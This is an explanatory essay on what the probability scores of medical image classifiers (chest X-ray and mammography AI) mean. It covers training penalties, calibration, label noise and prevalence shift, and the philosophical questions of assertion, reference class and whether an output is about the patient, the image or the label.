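# Whether the probability outputs of medical image classifiers are assertions

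## From labelled scans to a number on the screen

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Most of the categories are diseases or visible signs of disease, such as pneumonia, fluid around a lung or a broken rib. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the people who build these programs usually call it a probability. A doctor who sees "pneumonia 0.85" next to a patient's X-ray will take it as information about the patient, and may well take it as a second opinion. Whether it is either is as much a philosophical question as a technical one, partly because an opinion has to be someone's and it is not obvious whose this would be.

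Hospitals now use such programs every day. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments have AI tools, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* (June 2026), up from 69% a year earlier (the college's press release, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains*). The most common use, in 58% of departments, is helping radiologists interpret images. About a quarter use AI to move urgent scans up the queue, and 11% use it to draft reports. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, now lists 1,039 AI tools for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

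### Training a network to match labels

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is a good example because it describes every step. The team started with 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Another team had already labelled each image with up to 14 diseases by running software over the radiologists' reports. The software derived the labels from those written descriptions, not from the images, and some labels are wrong. For the pneumonia task, Rajpurkar's team counted every image labelled "pneumonia" as a 1 and every other image as a 0.

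The classifier is a neural network, made up of 121 layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit the scores to the labels. The team shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels and fed them in 16 at a time. After each batch, a formula computed a penalty from the gap between the scores and the labels, and the training program changed every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the penalty.

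The penalty is −ln(score) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − score) if the label is 0. A score of 0.85 therefore gets a penalty of 0.16 when the image carries the pneumonia label and 1.90 when it does not, so confident scores are penalised far more when they disagree with the label. Because few images had the pneumonia label, the team multiplied the penalties for those images by a larger factor than the rest, to stop the network from giving every image a low score. They kept the version of the network with the lowest penalty on a further 6,351 images that had not been used in the adjustments. This procedure rewards agreement with the labels and never checks the patients themselves.

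Now suppose that a man of 60 comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and a radiographer takes a frontal X-ray of his chest. The weights no longer change. His pixels go in at one end, and the last layer produces a single raw value, which can be any number, positive or negative. His is 1.73. The raw value is awkward to read, so a final formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Rajpurkar and colleagues used the sigmoid function, where z is the raw value and e is about 2.718:

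score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A raw value of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Large positive values give scores close to 1, and large negative values give scores close to 0. The man's 1.73 gives 0.85, so the output is "pneumonia 0.85". His cough and fever did not affect the score, because the classifier received only the image.

When the same team extended their network to all 14 diseases, they had it output 14 raw values and applied the sigmoid to each separately. These scores need not sum to 1. The man could get 0.85 for pneumonia, 0.70 for fluid around the lung and 0.40 for an enlarged heart, which add up to 1.95. That total is not an error, because one person can have all three.

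Designers who assume that exactly one category on the list applies generally use a different formula, the softmax function. For a list of k categories with raw values z₁ to zₖ, it is:

score for category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Each softmax score is one category's share of a common total, so the scores add up to 1 whatever the image shows, even if a chest classifier is given an X-ray of a knee. If the categories are pneumonia, collapsed lung and normal, with raw values of 2.0, 0 and −1.2, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 0.30. Dividing each by their total, 8.69, gives scores of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. If the designers then add a fourth category, tumour, with a raw value of 2.0, and we assume for simplicity that the other raw values stay the same, pneumonia's score drops to 0.46, whereas a sigmoid score would not change.

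Two programs can thus both print 0.85 for the same man and mean rather different things by it, in whatever sense a program's output means anything. The softmax score sets pneumonia against its listed rivals, while the sigmoid score sets it against its own absence. (With only two categories the difference disappears: softmax then gives exactly the sigmoid of the gap between the two raw values.)

### What the clinician sees

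The displays that show doctors the score vary a good deal. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, describe one that has run for about a year and a half in the emergency department of a hospital in Mardin, Türkiye. The program processes each chest X-ray as it reaches the hospital's image archive. The doctor sees a coloured box around part of the image, the name of the finding, and a score from 1 to 100, with highlighting for scores of 50 or more.

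Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested the same product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Türkiye and Bulgaria. Their data included the boxes and a yes-or-no flag for each of seven findings, but not the scores behind the flags, so they could not check whether the scores agreed with how often patients had the disease. In data of this kind, the man's 0.85 and a score of 0.51 would both appear as "yes".

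Other products use words. The software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* marks a finding as "positive" with a solid box or "doubtful" with a dashed one, and a designer could also print "likely" for anything above 0.8. Heat maps are also common. To make one, Rajpurkar and colleagues took the grids of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Each grid records how strongly a visual feature is present at each place in the image. They multiplied each grid by the weight that connects its feature to the disease, added the results together, scaled the sum to the size of the X-ray, and overlaid it in colour. The bright patches show which regions raised the score most.

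Researchers describe the number inconsistently, even when writing about the same product. Three papers on Lunit INSIGHT, a widely sold program, are an example. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* says the score reflects the tool's certainty. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* calls it an estimate of likelihood, and *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* calls it the probability that an abnormal lesion exists. Certainty is a state of mind, and a program's score might help indicate whether a lesion exists even if the program has no certainty.

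### Four questions about one output

Does the output have content? The content of an output is what it represents as being so, and it can be true or false of something. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, requires any theory of the subject to allow for representations that get things wrong. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented bank customer, Lucie, to whom a neural network assigns a credit score of 550. When she asks what the number means, the bank tells her that it measures her creditworthiness. She then asks what makes it mean that, which is harder to answer. The bank can show her the weights and explain that the network was fitted to the past verdicts of human assessors. But it admits that other training data could have turned the same starting network into a program for estimating her politics. Likewise, the sigmoid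 that gave 0.85 for pneumonia could be used in a program that sorts cats from dogs, so the formula alone cannot make the number mean anything about pneumonia.

If the number does have content, that content might be about the man's lungs, the image, or the label that someone would have attached to the image. "This picture closely resembles the ones labelled pneumonia" could be true while "this man has pneumonia" is false.

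The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. Someone who asserts a content puts it forward as true and can be held to it. A content can also be expressed without being asserted, a point the entry traces to the logicians Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. A doctor who writes "if this is pneumonia, repeat the X-ray in six weeks" has used the words "this is pneumonia" without claiming that it is. So even if "pneumonia 0.85" is about the patient, someone must still claim it for it to be an assertion, and it is fair to ask who does.

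The last question is whether the program believes what its output represents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true". A belief typically disposes the believer to act accordingly. Philosophers also speak of credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A score uses the same scale, but that doesn't show that a program with a score of 0.85 is 85% sure, since a fuel gauge also runs from empty to full and nobody thinks it is sure of anything.

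These questions can have different answers even in ordinary cases. A thermometer under a boy's tongue shows 39.2 °C. Most people would agree that the reading has content, since it can be wrong, and that it is about the boy. If he has been holding the thermometer against a radiator, the reading is accurate about the tip of the thermometer but false about him. The nurse who writes 39.2 on his chart makes a claim, but the thermometer does not. On belief, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that much of the classic literature counted devices like thermostats as believers only in a borrowed sense or on theories that make belief a matter of dispositions.

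In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to produce the noise "That's red" in just the circumstances in which a human observer would say it. The two are equally reliable, but on his view only the human makes a claim. The parrot does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green", and it takes on no commitment that it could be asked to defend. People who know the parrot can still draw conclusions from the noise, as they do from a measuring instrument, so the noise may have content for them and none for the bird. Parrots presumably do believe some things, about food for instance, so even a creature with a mind can produce an English sentence without asserting anything.

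A classifier with separate sigmoids is somewhat like the parrot, because nothing in its formula makes one label exclude another. If its list included both "pneumonia" and "normal chest", it could give each a score of 0.85. Softmax would prevent this by dividing the scores so that they sum to 1, but that is hardly the grasp of incompatibility Brandom has in mind.

All four answers are normally yes for a radiologist's signed report ("right lower lobe pneumonia", with a name underneath). A tired radiologist may sign a draft that she privately doubts, but she has still asserted that the patient has pneumonia, and her colleagues can hold her to it. She may also suspect a tumour and leave it out of the report, in which case she hasn't asserted what she believes. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that an AI tool for stroke scans slowed the work down, because its output was often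 wrong and whoever wrote the report then had to explain why.

"Pneumonia 0.85" contains a number, like a thermometer reading, and words, like a parrot's speech, and it sits in the patient's file like a report. This is probably why people switch so easily between these descriptions of it. The switching matters because doctors act on these outputs. Cırıl and colleagues showed 231 emergency doctors 20 chest X-rays, first without and then with a program's annotations. In the subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), the doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times before seeing the annotation, and they changed 211 of those answers to a request for a CT scan after seeing it. Every annotation in the study was correct, so nobody knows what the same doctors would have done with a wrong one.

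If 0.85 is like a thermometer reading, the doctor treating the man with the cough may infer pneumonia from it only to the extent that she knows how well the device tracks pneumonia in patients like him, and she is responsible for that inference. If it is an assertion that he probably has pneumonia, she may ask whoever made it for their grounds and expect them to share the blame if he turns out to have had a tumour.

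## What the number is a probability of

A doctor who reads "pneumonia 0.85" as a chance will probably take it to mean that about 85 in 100 patients like this one have pneumonia. Dina Babushkina and Athanasios Votsis argued in 2022 that this is a mistake, because the output is not a claim about how likely any event is. In their example, a classifier returns "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, and 5% tuberculosis". A doctor concludes that the patient most likely has pneumonia, then that this is a case of pneumonia, and prescribes for it. Babushkina and Votsis think the doctor's reasoning goes wrong at the first step.

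Babushkina and Votsis argue from three premises. The first is that the developers put no representative frequencies into the program. A claim that pneumonia is 85% likely would have to rest on how often it occurs given evidence of this kind, and a collection of training images is neither a cross-section of a population nor a record over time. The second is that the categories are not exclusive. On their account, the statistics of events deals with clearly defined outcomes that rule each other out, but lung diseases can occur together, as when a tumour blocks an airway and causes pneumonia behind it. They think this premise holds even if someone does collect a representative sample. The third is that training fits weights to arrangements of pixels, which are patterns in space, whereas they treat "how often" as a question about patterns in time.

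One proposal is to read the number as a degree of possibility rather than a probability, in the sense used by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Zadeh's example is Hans, who could easily eat three eggs for breakfast (possibility 1) but seldom does (probability 0.1). On this reading, an output of 0.85 for pneumonia measures how easily that category can be applied to the case, and does not specify how probable pneumonia is.

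### What the training penalty rewards

The statistical reply begins with the penalty that the training program tries to reduce, which statisticians call log loss. Take a group of training images that all get the same score, p, and let q be the share of them that carry the pneumonia label. Each labelled image costs −ln p and each of the others costs −ln(1 − p), so the average penalty over the group is:

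L(p) = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

To find the cheapest score, differentiate with respect to p:

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The first derivative is zero when q(1 − p) = p(1 − q), which simplifies to p = q. The second derivative, q/p² + (1 − q)/(1 − p)², is always positive, so the only score that minimizes the loss is q, the share of the group that carries the label.

Suppose a network gives the same score to 100 training images, 85 of which carry the label. The average cross-entropy loss per image is 0.423 if the score is 0.85, 0.493 if it is 0.95, and 0.484 if it is 0.70, so training to minimize the loss pushes the score toward 0.85. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to treat every distinct image separately, the score would be the probability of the label given the image in the training population. Real collections contain hardly any identical X-rays, so in practice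 the network has to pool images that share features.

The same holds for softmax, whose scores must add up to 1. If developers attach exactly one label to each image, the scores that minimise −(q₁ ln p₁ + … + qₖ ln pₖ) are again the label shares q₁, …, qₖ. An ideal "85/10/5" would therefore mean that 85% of the training images like this one had the label pneumonia, 10% cancer and 5% tuberculosis.

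This refutes the premise about space and time. The pixels are spatial, but each image comes with a label, and the labels supply frequencies without a separate table of them. A frequency also does not need a time order. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, uses the term "enumerative probability" for the share of a finite set of individuals who have some attribute, such as being a smoker. A classifier can predict whether the man with the cough has pneumonia, even though he either already has it or does not. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that a prediction need not concern the future, as long as the answer was not available to whatever made the prediction.

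The premise about exclusive categories doesn't count against a classifier with separate sigmoids, because a label and its absence do exclude each other. It is a stronger objection to softmax, because someone had to assign a patient with both a tumour and pneumonia to a single category, and the score will depend on the rule they used. Even so, the score is still a probability of an awkwardly defined label.

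The possibility reading also fits poorly with log loss, which pushes scores towards frequencies regardless of how easily a category might be attached. A network that output 1 for something that happens one time in ten would incur an unlimited penalty the other nine times, because −ln(1 − p) grows without bound as p approaches 1.

Only the premise about representative frequencies still holds, and in an altered form. The classifier's output does depend on frequencies, but they are the frequencies of labels in a particular collection, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this collection resembles the patients in a given hospital.

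The derivation also assumes the plain penalty, and developers often change it, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did to make up for the shortage of pneumonia labels. If an image with the label counts w times as much as one without it, the cheapest score is no longer q but:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 19, a group in which only 23% of images carry the label gets an ideal score of 0.85. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, warns that this kind of reweighting shifts the probabilities. Label smoothing, another common change, replaces the 1s and 0s with slightly softer targets. With two categories and the setting used in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), an image whose label share is 0.85 has an ideal score of about 0.83. So people need to know which penalty produced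 a score to know what it is a probability of.

### From the label to the disease

Suppose the penalty was the plain one and the training was perfect. The score is then the probability that an image like this one carries the label, and labels are sometimes wrong. Imagine software that reads radiologists' reports and attaches the pneumonia label to 70% of the patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity is 0.70) and correctly withholds it from 95% of those who do not (its specificity is 0.95). Among patients whose images look like the man's, suppose that 90% really have pneumonia. The share with the label is:

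0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.63 + 0.005 = 0.635

An ideal score would be 0.635, although the chance of pneumonia is 0.90. With this labeller, ideal scores range from 0.05, if no patient in the group has the disease, to 0.70, if every patient does. If a network trained on its labels outputs 0.85, that score cannot be ideal.

The calculation assumes that the labeller's errors don't depend on the image, given whether the patient has pneumonia, which is seldom quite true. Radiologists tend to describe a dense white patch plainly and a faint one in hedged language, so software that reads their reports will probably miss more of the faint cases. If so, the labels are more reliable than 0.70 for obvious images and less reliable for subtle ones, and no single formula converts the score back into a probability of disease.

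Sometimes the label records what a radiologist wrote rather than whether disease is present. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford in which each finding is marked as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. They followed a common policy and counted "uncertain" as positive and "not mentioned" as negative. If a radiologist wrote that she could not rule out fluid around the lung, the label was 1, the same as if she had definitely seen it. If she wrote nothing about fluid, the label was 0. An ideal score from this training is roughly the probability that a report would mention fluid as present or possible, whereas the doctor wants the probability that fluid is present.

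### From the training set to the emergency department

Even if the labels are also perfect, the score still depends on prevalence, the share of patients in the group who have the disease. If half the training images came from patients with pneumonia, a score of 0.85 for the man's image would probably be too high at a hospital where only 5% of the patients who have a chest X-ray have pneumonia.

The calculation is easier in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A score of 0.85 means odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. Before anyone looked at the image, the odds in the training set were 0.50/0.50, or 1, so seeing the image multiplied the odds by 5.67. In the hospital, the odds before the X-ray are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 5.67 gives 0.298, and converting that back into a probability gives 0.298/1.298, or about 0.23.

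| Prevalence in the new group | Odds before the X-ray | Odds after the X-ray | Chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5.67 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.05 |

The same output of 0.85 can correspond to a chance of pneumonia well above one half or to a chance of one in twenty. The reweighting by 19 described above has the same effect, making a collection with 5% prevalence behave like one with 50%.

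Developers use collections rich in disease because a network needs many examples of cancer to learn from, and a test with only a few cancers reveals little about how well the network detects them. The maker of Transpara, a program for reading mammograms, described a test set of 10,207 examinations, of which 1,350 (13%) showed cancer, in a summary it sent to the US regulator, which published it with the clearance letter (FDA, 2024). Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed up 24,427 routine screening mammograms read with an earlier version of the program and found cancer in fewer than 1% (*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*).

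The odds calculation assumes that images with pneumonia look the same in both places and that images without it do too, so that only the proportion of the two differs. A new scanner or a different kind of patient breaks this assumption, making the multiplier of 5.67 wrong as well as the starting odds.

### Measuring whether scores match frequencies

The ideal score also depends on training reaching the true minimum, which it does not do because training sets are finite. Each training image appears with only one label, and a network with millions of weights can come close to memorising those labels. Once it labels nearly every training image correctly, the easiest way to reduce the training loss further is to push the scores towards 0 and 1. These scores are too extreme on new images. Checking the network on images not used to adjust its weights, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did, reduces this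 problem but does not remove it.

Whether the scores are in fact too extreme is a question about calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its scores agree with frequencies: of the cases scored 0.85, about 85% are positive. Since few cases score exactly 0.85, researchers sort the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin they compare the average score with the share of positive cases. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of cases in it:

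expected calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share positive in bin − average score in bin|

For example, a classifier might give 900 of 1,000 patients a score of about 0.05 and the other 100 a score of about 0.85, when 4% of the first group and 60% of the second have pneumonia. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.25, so the expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.034. This looks excellent, but anyone who relied on the 0.85 would be badly misled, and the patients with high scores are the ones doctors will act on.

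Researchers know about this weakness and others. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes the measure as biased and dependent on the choice of bins. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) puts an equal number of cases in each bin because scores for uncommon findings crowd together near zero. Both papers also report the Brier score, the average of (score − outcome)², which needs no bins. The second paper compares its networks' Brier scores with that of a dummy that gives every patient the prevalence as a score. This comparison is useful because the dummy is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. If 5% of patients have pneumonia and everyone scores 0.05, the frequencies match.

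When scores are miscalibrated, developers can correct them after training. Guo and colleagues popularised a simple method, temperature scaling, in a 2017 paper that showed how badly calibrated the networks of the time were. It divides every raw value by a constant T before the final formula. The man's raw value was 1.73. With T = 2 it becomes 0.865 and his score falls from 0.85 to 0.70. With T = 0.8 it becomes 2.16 and his score rises to 0.90. The developers choose T to minimise log loss on a set of cases kept aside for the purpose, and the patients' ranking by score stays the same.

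Recalibration can work very well on images from the same source as those used to fit it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error by 85 to 95% in the same team's earlier study of cervical cell images. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), three networks that grade diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs had calibration errors of 4.4, 5.8 and 6.7 percentage points, which a correction reduced to 3.0, 4.8 and 4.9. Errors of that size would matter little to most doctors if they stayed that size from one hospital to the next.

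A classifier's probabilities may not stay calibrated on images from another hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained two types of network on 191,027 images from CheXpert and tested them on about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. The expected calibration errors were 0.022 and 0.049 for pneumothorax, and 0.181 and 0.100 for fluid around the lung. The small errors for pneumothorax are less reassuring than they look, because the condition is uncommon and easy negative cases dominate the average. When the networks gave a wrong answer, the average score for that answer was between 0.70 and 0.83 across the two findings.

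The team then tried temperature scaling, with constants fitted on 202 images from the home collection. All four constants came out below 1, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. In Boston the correction hardly changed the overall calibration error, and it raised the average confidence of the wrong answers in every case, for instance from 0.72 to 0.76 for one network on fluid. The poor transfer may be partly due to what the networks had learned. One network relied most on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 pneumothoraces it detected with high confidence, and in all 8 of its high-confidence false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suspect that catheters inserted on the right side caused many of the Stanford cases. This is only a plausible guess, because the evidence is a few heat maps.

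Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 420 networks and eight tasks, four of them medical (chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and tissue slides). They measured calibration before and after a change of scanner, population, prevalence or staining method. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks also improved calibration. For single networks, the best corrections were fitted on images that included some unrelated photographs of textures. This improved calibration in new settings but often worsened it in the original one.

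Because of that trade-off, the same weights and the same X-ray can give different probabilities depending on whether an engineer included pictures of textures in the fitting set. This makes it hard to treat 0.85 as something the program has found out about the patient. Both numbers may be reasonable, and the engineer has to decide for which group of patients the scores should match the frequencies.

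Calibration studies have the same problem with labels. In Zhang's study, the Boston labels also came from software that reads reports. Perfect calibration would have meant that 85% of the images scored 0.85 carried the label, but it would not have shown how many of the patients had the disease.

### Scores that only rank

Some products output scores that are not probabilities but are easy to mistake for them. Transpara scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 and each suspicious region from 1 to 100. In its summary for the FDA, the maker describes the first scale as one of "increasing likelihood of cancer" and says of the second only that higher scores mean more suspicion. Neither description gives the probability of cancer for a particular score.

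According to the summary for an earlier version, which the firm Innolitics reproduces in its database of FDA records, the maker set the 1-to-10 scale so that about 10% of mammograms without cancer fall into each category. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, a study of the program in breast screening, describes the scale in nearly the same way, with roughly 10% of examinations at each score. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is in roughly the top tenth, and a score of 8 doesn't mean an 80% probability of cancer.

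The design limits how high the chance of cancer can be at the top score, 10. In the largest group that Ambinder's team studied, 8.5 of every 1,000 women had cancer. About 99 of the healthy women in every 1,000 will score 10. Even if every woman with cancer also scored 10, the chance of cancer at that score would be 8.5 out of about 108, or 8%.

The same caution applies to the region scores. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of version 1.7, any region score of 60 or more gives the whole examination a score of 10. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, report that a later version uses a proprietary look-up table to convert the highest region score into the examination score. They also took repeated X-rays of an artificial breast containing an artificial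 tumour. Five exposures at the usual clinical settings, with nothing changed in between, gave the tumour scores from 33 to 56. If these scores were percentages, repeating the exposure could have raised the chance of cancer from 33% to 56%.

A ranking can still be useful. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The maker reports an AUC of 0.960 for ordinary mammograms. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUC, so a high AUC is no evidence that the scores are probabilities.

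People can turn a ranking into probabilities by counting the cancers at each level. Transpara's maker did this for the program's three categories of examination, and told users to expect 0.25 cancers per 1,000 in the low category, 4 in the intermediate and 167 in the elevated. Ambinder and colleagues did their own count among women with no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small metal marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample), and found 0.6, 10.4 and 136 per 1,000. The elevated category covers raw scores from 75 to 98, but fewer than 14% of the women in it had cancer.

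Other makers do claim that their program's output is a probability. The Innolitics database also describes a mammography program that gives a woman's chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years as a percentage. Its maker tested both calibration and ranking on 77,511 examinations. A clinic may therefore use two programs that produce different kinds of number, and its staff can't tell which is which from the digits alone.

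### Whether one patient has a probability

Suppose the labels are accurate, the prevalence is correct and the scores are well calibrated. The man with the cough scores 0.85, and 85% of patients with that score have pneumonia. Is 0.85 *his* chance of having it?

The patient's probability of pneumonia depends on which group he is counted in. Among patients who had a chest X-ray in this hospital, 5% have pneumonia, and at that prevalence a score of 0.85 from a classifier trained on a balanced set becomes 0.23. Among men of 60 with a cough and a fever, the prevalence might be 20%, and the same score becomes 0.59. He belongs to both groups, as every person belongs to indefinitely many, and the probability changes with the group used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

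The statistician Dawid considers how likely a man called Sam is to die within a year. An insurer can look up people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking and exercise, and count how many died within a year. But the answer depends on which characteristics the insurer chose, and ignores whatever else anyone knows about Sam. It would help if the figure approached a limit as the insurer matched Sam on more details. Dawid calls such a limit "deep" risk and finds little reason to believe that it exists. Evidence for it would also be hard to collect, because adding details leaves fewer people who match, and eventually only Sam himself.

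The difficulty is even greater in diagnosis, because the state of the man's lungs is already fixed. Matching on everything, including what is growing in his airways, would give a probability of 0 or 1. Any number in between reflects how much the person or program making the prediction has left out.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that practically every interpretation of probability runs into some version of this problem, not only those that define probability as frequency. As *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) explains, he separated a metaphysical question (is there a correct class, and so a correct probability?) from an epistemological one (how could anyone find it?), and thought that at best the first could be solved. He suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, John Smith has a chance of living to 61 only given some description of him, such as that he is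 an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Likewise, the 0.85 for the X-ray could only be the chance of pneumonia given this image, in this population.

In Ambinder's mammogram study, a woman's estimated chance of cancer depends on which class she is placed in. For a woman with a biopsy clip, no earlier surgery and an elevated result, the maker's figure gives a chance of about 17%. Among all the women in the study with an elevated result, 98 of 922 (11%) had cancer. Among those who also had a clip and no earlier surgery, 8 of 162 (5%) did. Theрercentage was lower in this group because the program raised more than twice as many false alarms for women with clips as for women with neither clips nor surgery, while cancer was about equally common in all the groups. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that such differences are normal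 in medicine. Methods that are all valid by the usual tests can give one patient very different risks, and there is no unique way to divide a population's risk among its members.

Höltgen accepts nearly all of this but denies that it is a problem. In his view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of what to take into account and a rule for turning that into a number. He thinks Hájek's conditional probabilities still leave something out, since two mortality tables can give different figures for the same class of consumptive Englishmen. A probability is useful when its method is calibrated on the sets of cases someone cares about, so people should choose the method accordingly. Both he and Dawid discuss Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because of figures for women with her gene mutation. Höltgen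 thinks she was right to see this as her own risk, provided she understood that a method had constructed the number and that it was not a fact discovered about her body. Dawid is more cautious. He calls the idea of individual risk deeply problematic in philosophy but still thinks people can use it in practice if they know the pitfalls.

Höltgen's answer works best for those who make many similar decisions. A hospital that X-rays 10,000 people a year can ask for scores that match the frequencies among them and use those scores to plan its beds. The man with the cough is concerned with only one case, his own. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for over a few grave decisions, such as how to treat a cancer, but he thinks a good record still gives some reason to rely on the next prediction.

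Dawid proposes a way to narrow the choice without first settling what an individual probability is, which is to take forecasts for individuals, whatever their source, and test them against groups. If it rains on alternate days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day will look good over the year but fail a check of only the odd-numbered days. Dawid makes the tests stricter until the forecasts have to match the frequencies in every subset that could be picked out using the forecaster's information. Forecasts that pass them all are essentially unique, though only relative to that information, and usually nobody can compute them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that although nobody can measure one person's probability, a large enough group can show that a model of such probabilities is wrong.

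By this test, 17% is the wrong figure for the woman with the clip. Applying it to all 162 women like her would have predicted 27 cancers, but there were 8. The 5% figure passes so far, but it is based on so few cases that the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 9.4%. Splitting the group further by age or breast density would make the women in it more similar to her, but would leave even fewer cancers to count.

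## Whether the output is about the patient, the image or the label

To check whether a score of 0.85 matches a frequency, a researcher first has to choose what to count. They could count patients who had pneumonia, images labeled as pneumonia, or X-rays from a portable scanner, and the scores might fit two of these about equally well. So a good fit doesn't settle whether a patient's score of 0.85 is about the patient's lungs, the image or the label.

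### A label, an image and a pattern

Babushkina and Votsis think that a classifier's probability output does not refer to the patient's lungs. They start from an old account of how words work, in which a word refers to a thing by expressing an idea of it. People have formed an idea of a certain kind of lung inflammation, and the word "pneumonia" refers to that condition because it expresses the idea. They argue that a classifier's "85% pneumonia" is not connected to the condition in this way, and that whatever meaning it has comes from an image, a label and a pattern.

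The image shows one aspect of the patient at one moment, and the program receives only its pixels. A doctor can tell the lungs from the rest of the image, while the program processes the background in the same way as the lungs. The developers understand "pneumonia" as a concept, but in training the label only separates one group of images from another. They could replace the word with "category 7" without changing a single weight. The pattern that training produces is a weighting of features that gives high scores to images from one group and low scores to images from the other.

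Babushkina and Votsis argue that training creates this pattern rather than discovering it. Training always produces some pattern, whereas someone looking for the mark of a disease may find none. The program then measures how well a new X-ray fits the pattern, and it can output only labels from its list. They conclude that the output relates features of an image to a label, that the program identifies nothing, and that it is more or less a coincidence when a patient scored as having pneumonia has it.

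Some evidence supports the claim that training always finds something. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, though presumably nobody thinks that a dislike of beans shows in the knees.

But "coincidence" is too strong, because the pattern carried over, at least in part, to people outside the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt Rajpurkar's network, trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on patients in Indiana. Its AUC there was 0.725, which is mediocre but well above the 0.5 that coincidence would give.

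The point about labels is correct but proves less than Babushkina and Votsis want it to. A thermometer has no concept of temperature, yet its reading is still about temperature. A radiologist also works from a picture, so working from a picture can't by itself prevent the program's output from being about the disease. Babushkina and Votsis would answer that the radiologist has a concept of the disease. The disagreement is then about whether something inside the program has to supply the output's meaning.

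### Meaning from outside the program

Cappelen and Dever think the meaning of a program's output comes mostly from outside the program, a view philosophers call externalism. They compare SmartCredit, the invented program that gave Lucie her credit score, with a few lines of code that test for prime numbers. The code divides 5009 by every number from 2 to 5008, finds no divisor, and prints that 5009 is prime. Anyone who reads the code can see why its output is about primes. Nobody can learn why a neural network's output is about something by reading its weights, and Cappelen and Dever think the weights are the wrong place to look. Similarly, a banknote has value because of what people do with banknotes, which no one would learn by examining its fibres under a microscope.

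They start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Richard Feynman's parents named him, other people picked up the name and passed it on, and eventually a stranger could refer to Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him. Training SmartCredit on old cases that people had marked as high or low risk plays the same role as the naming, and ties its output to the property of being high risk.

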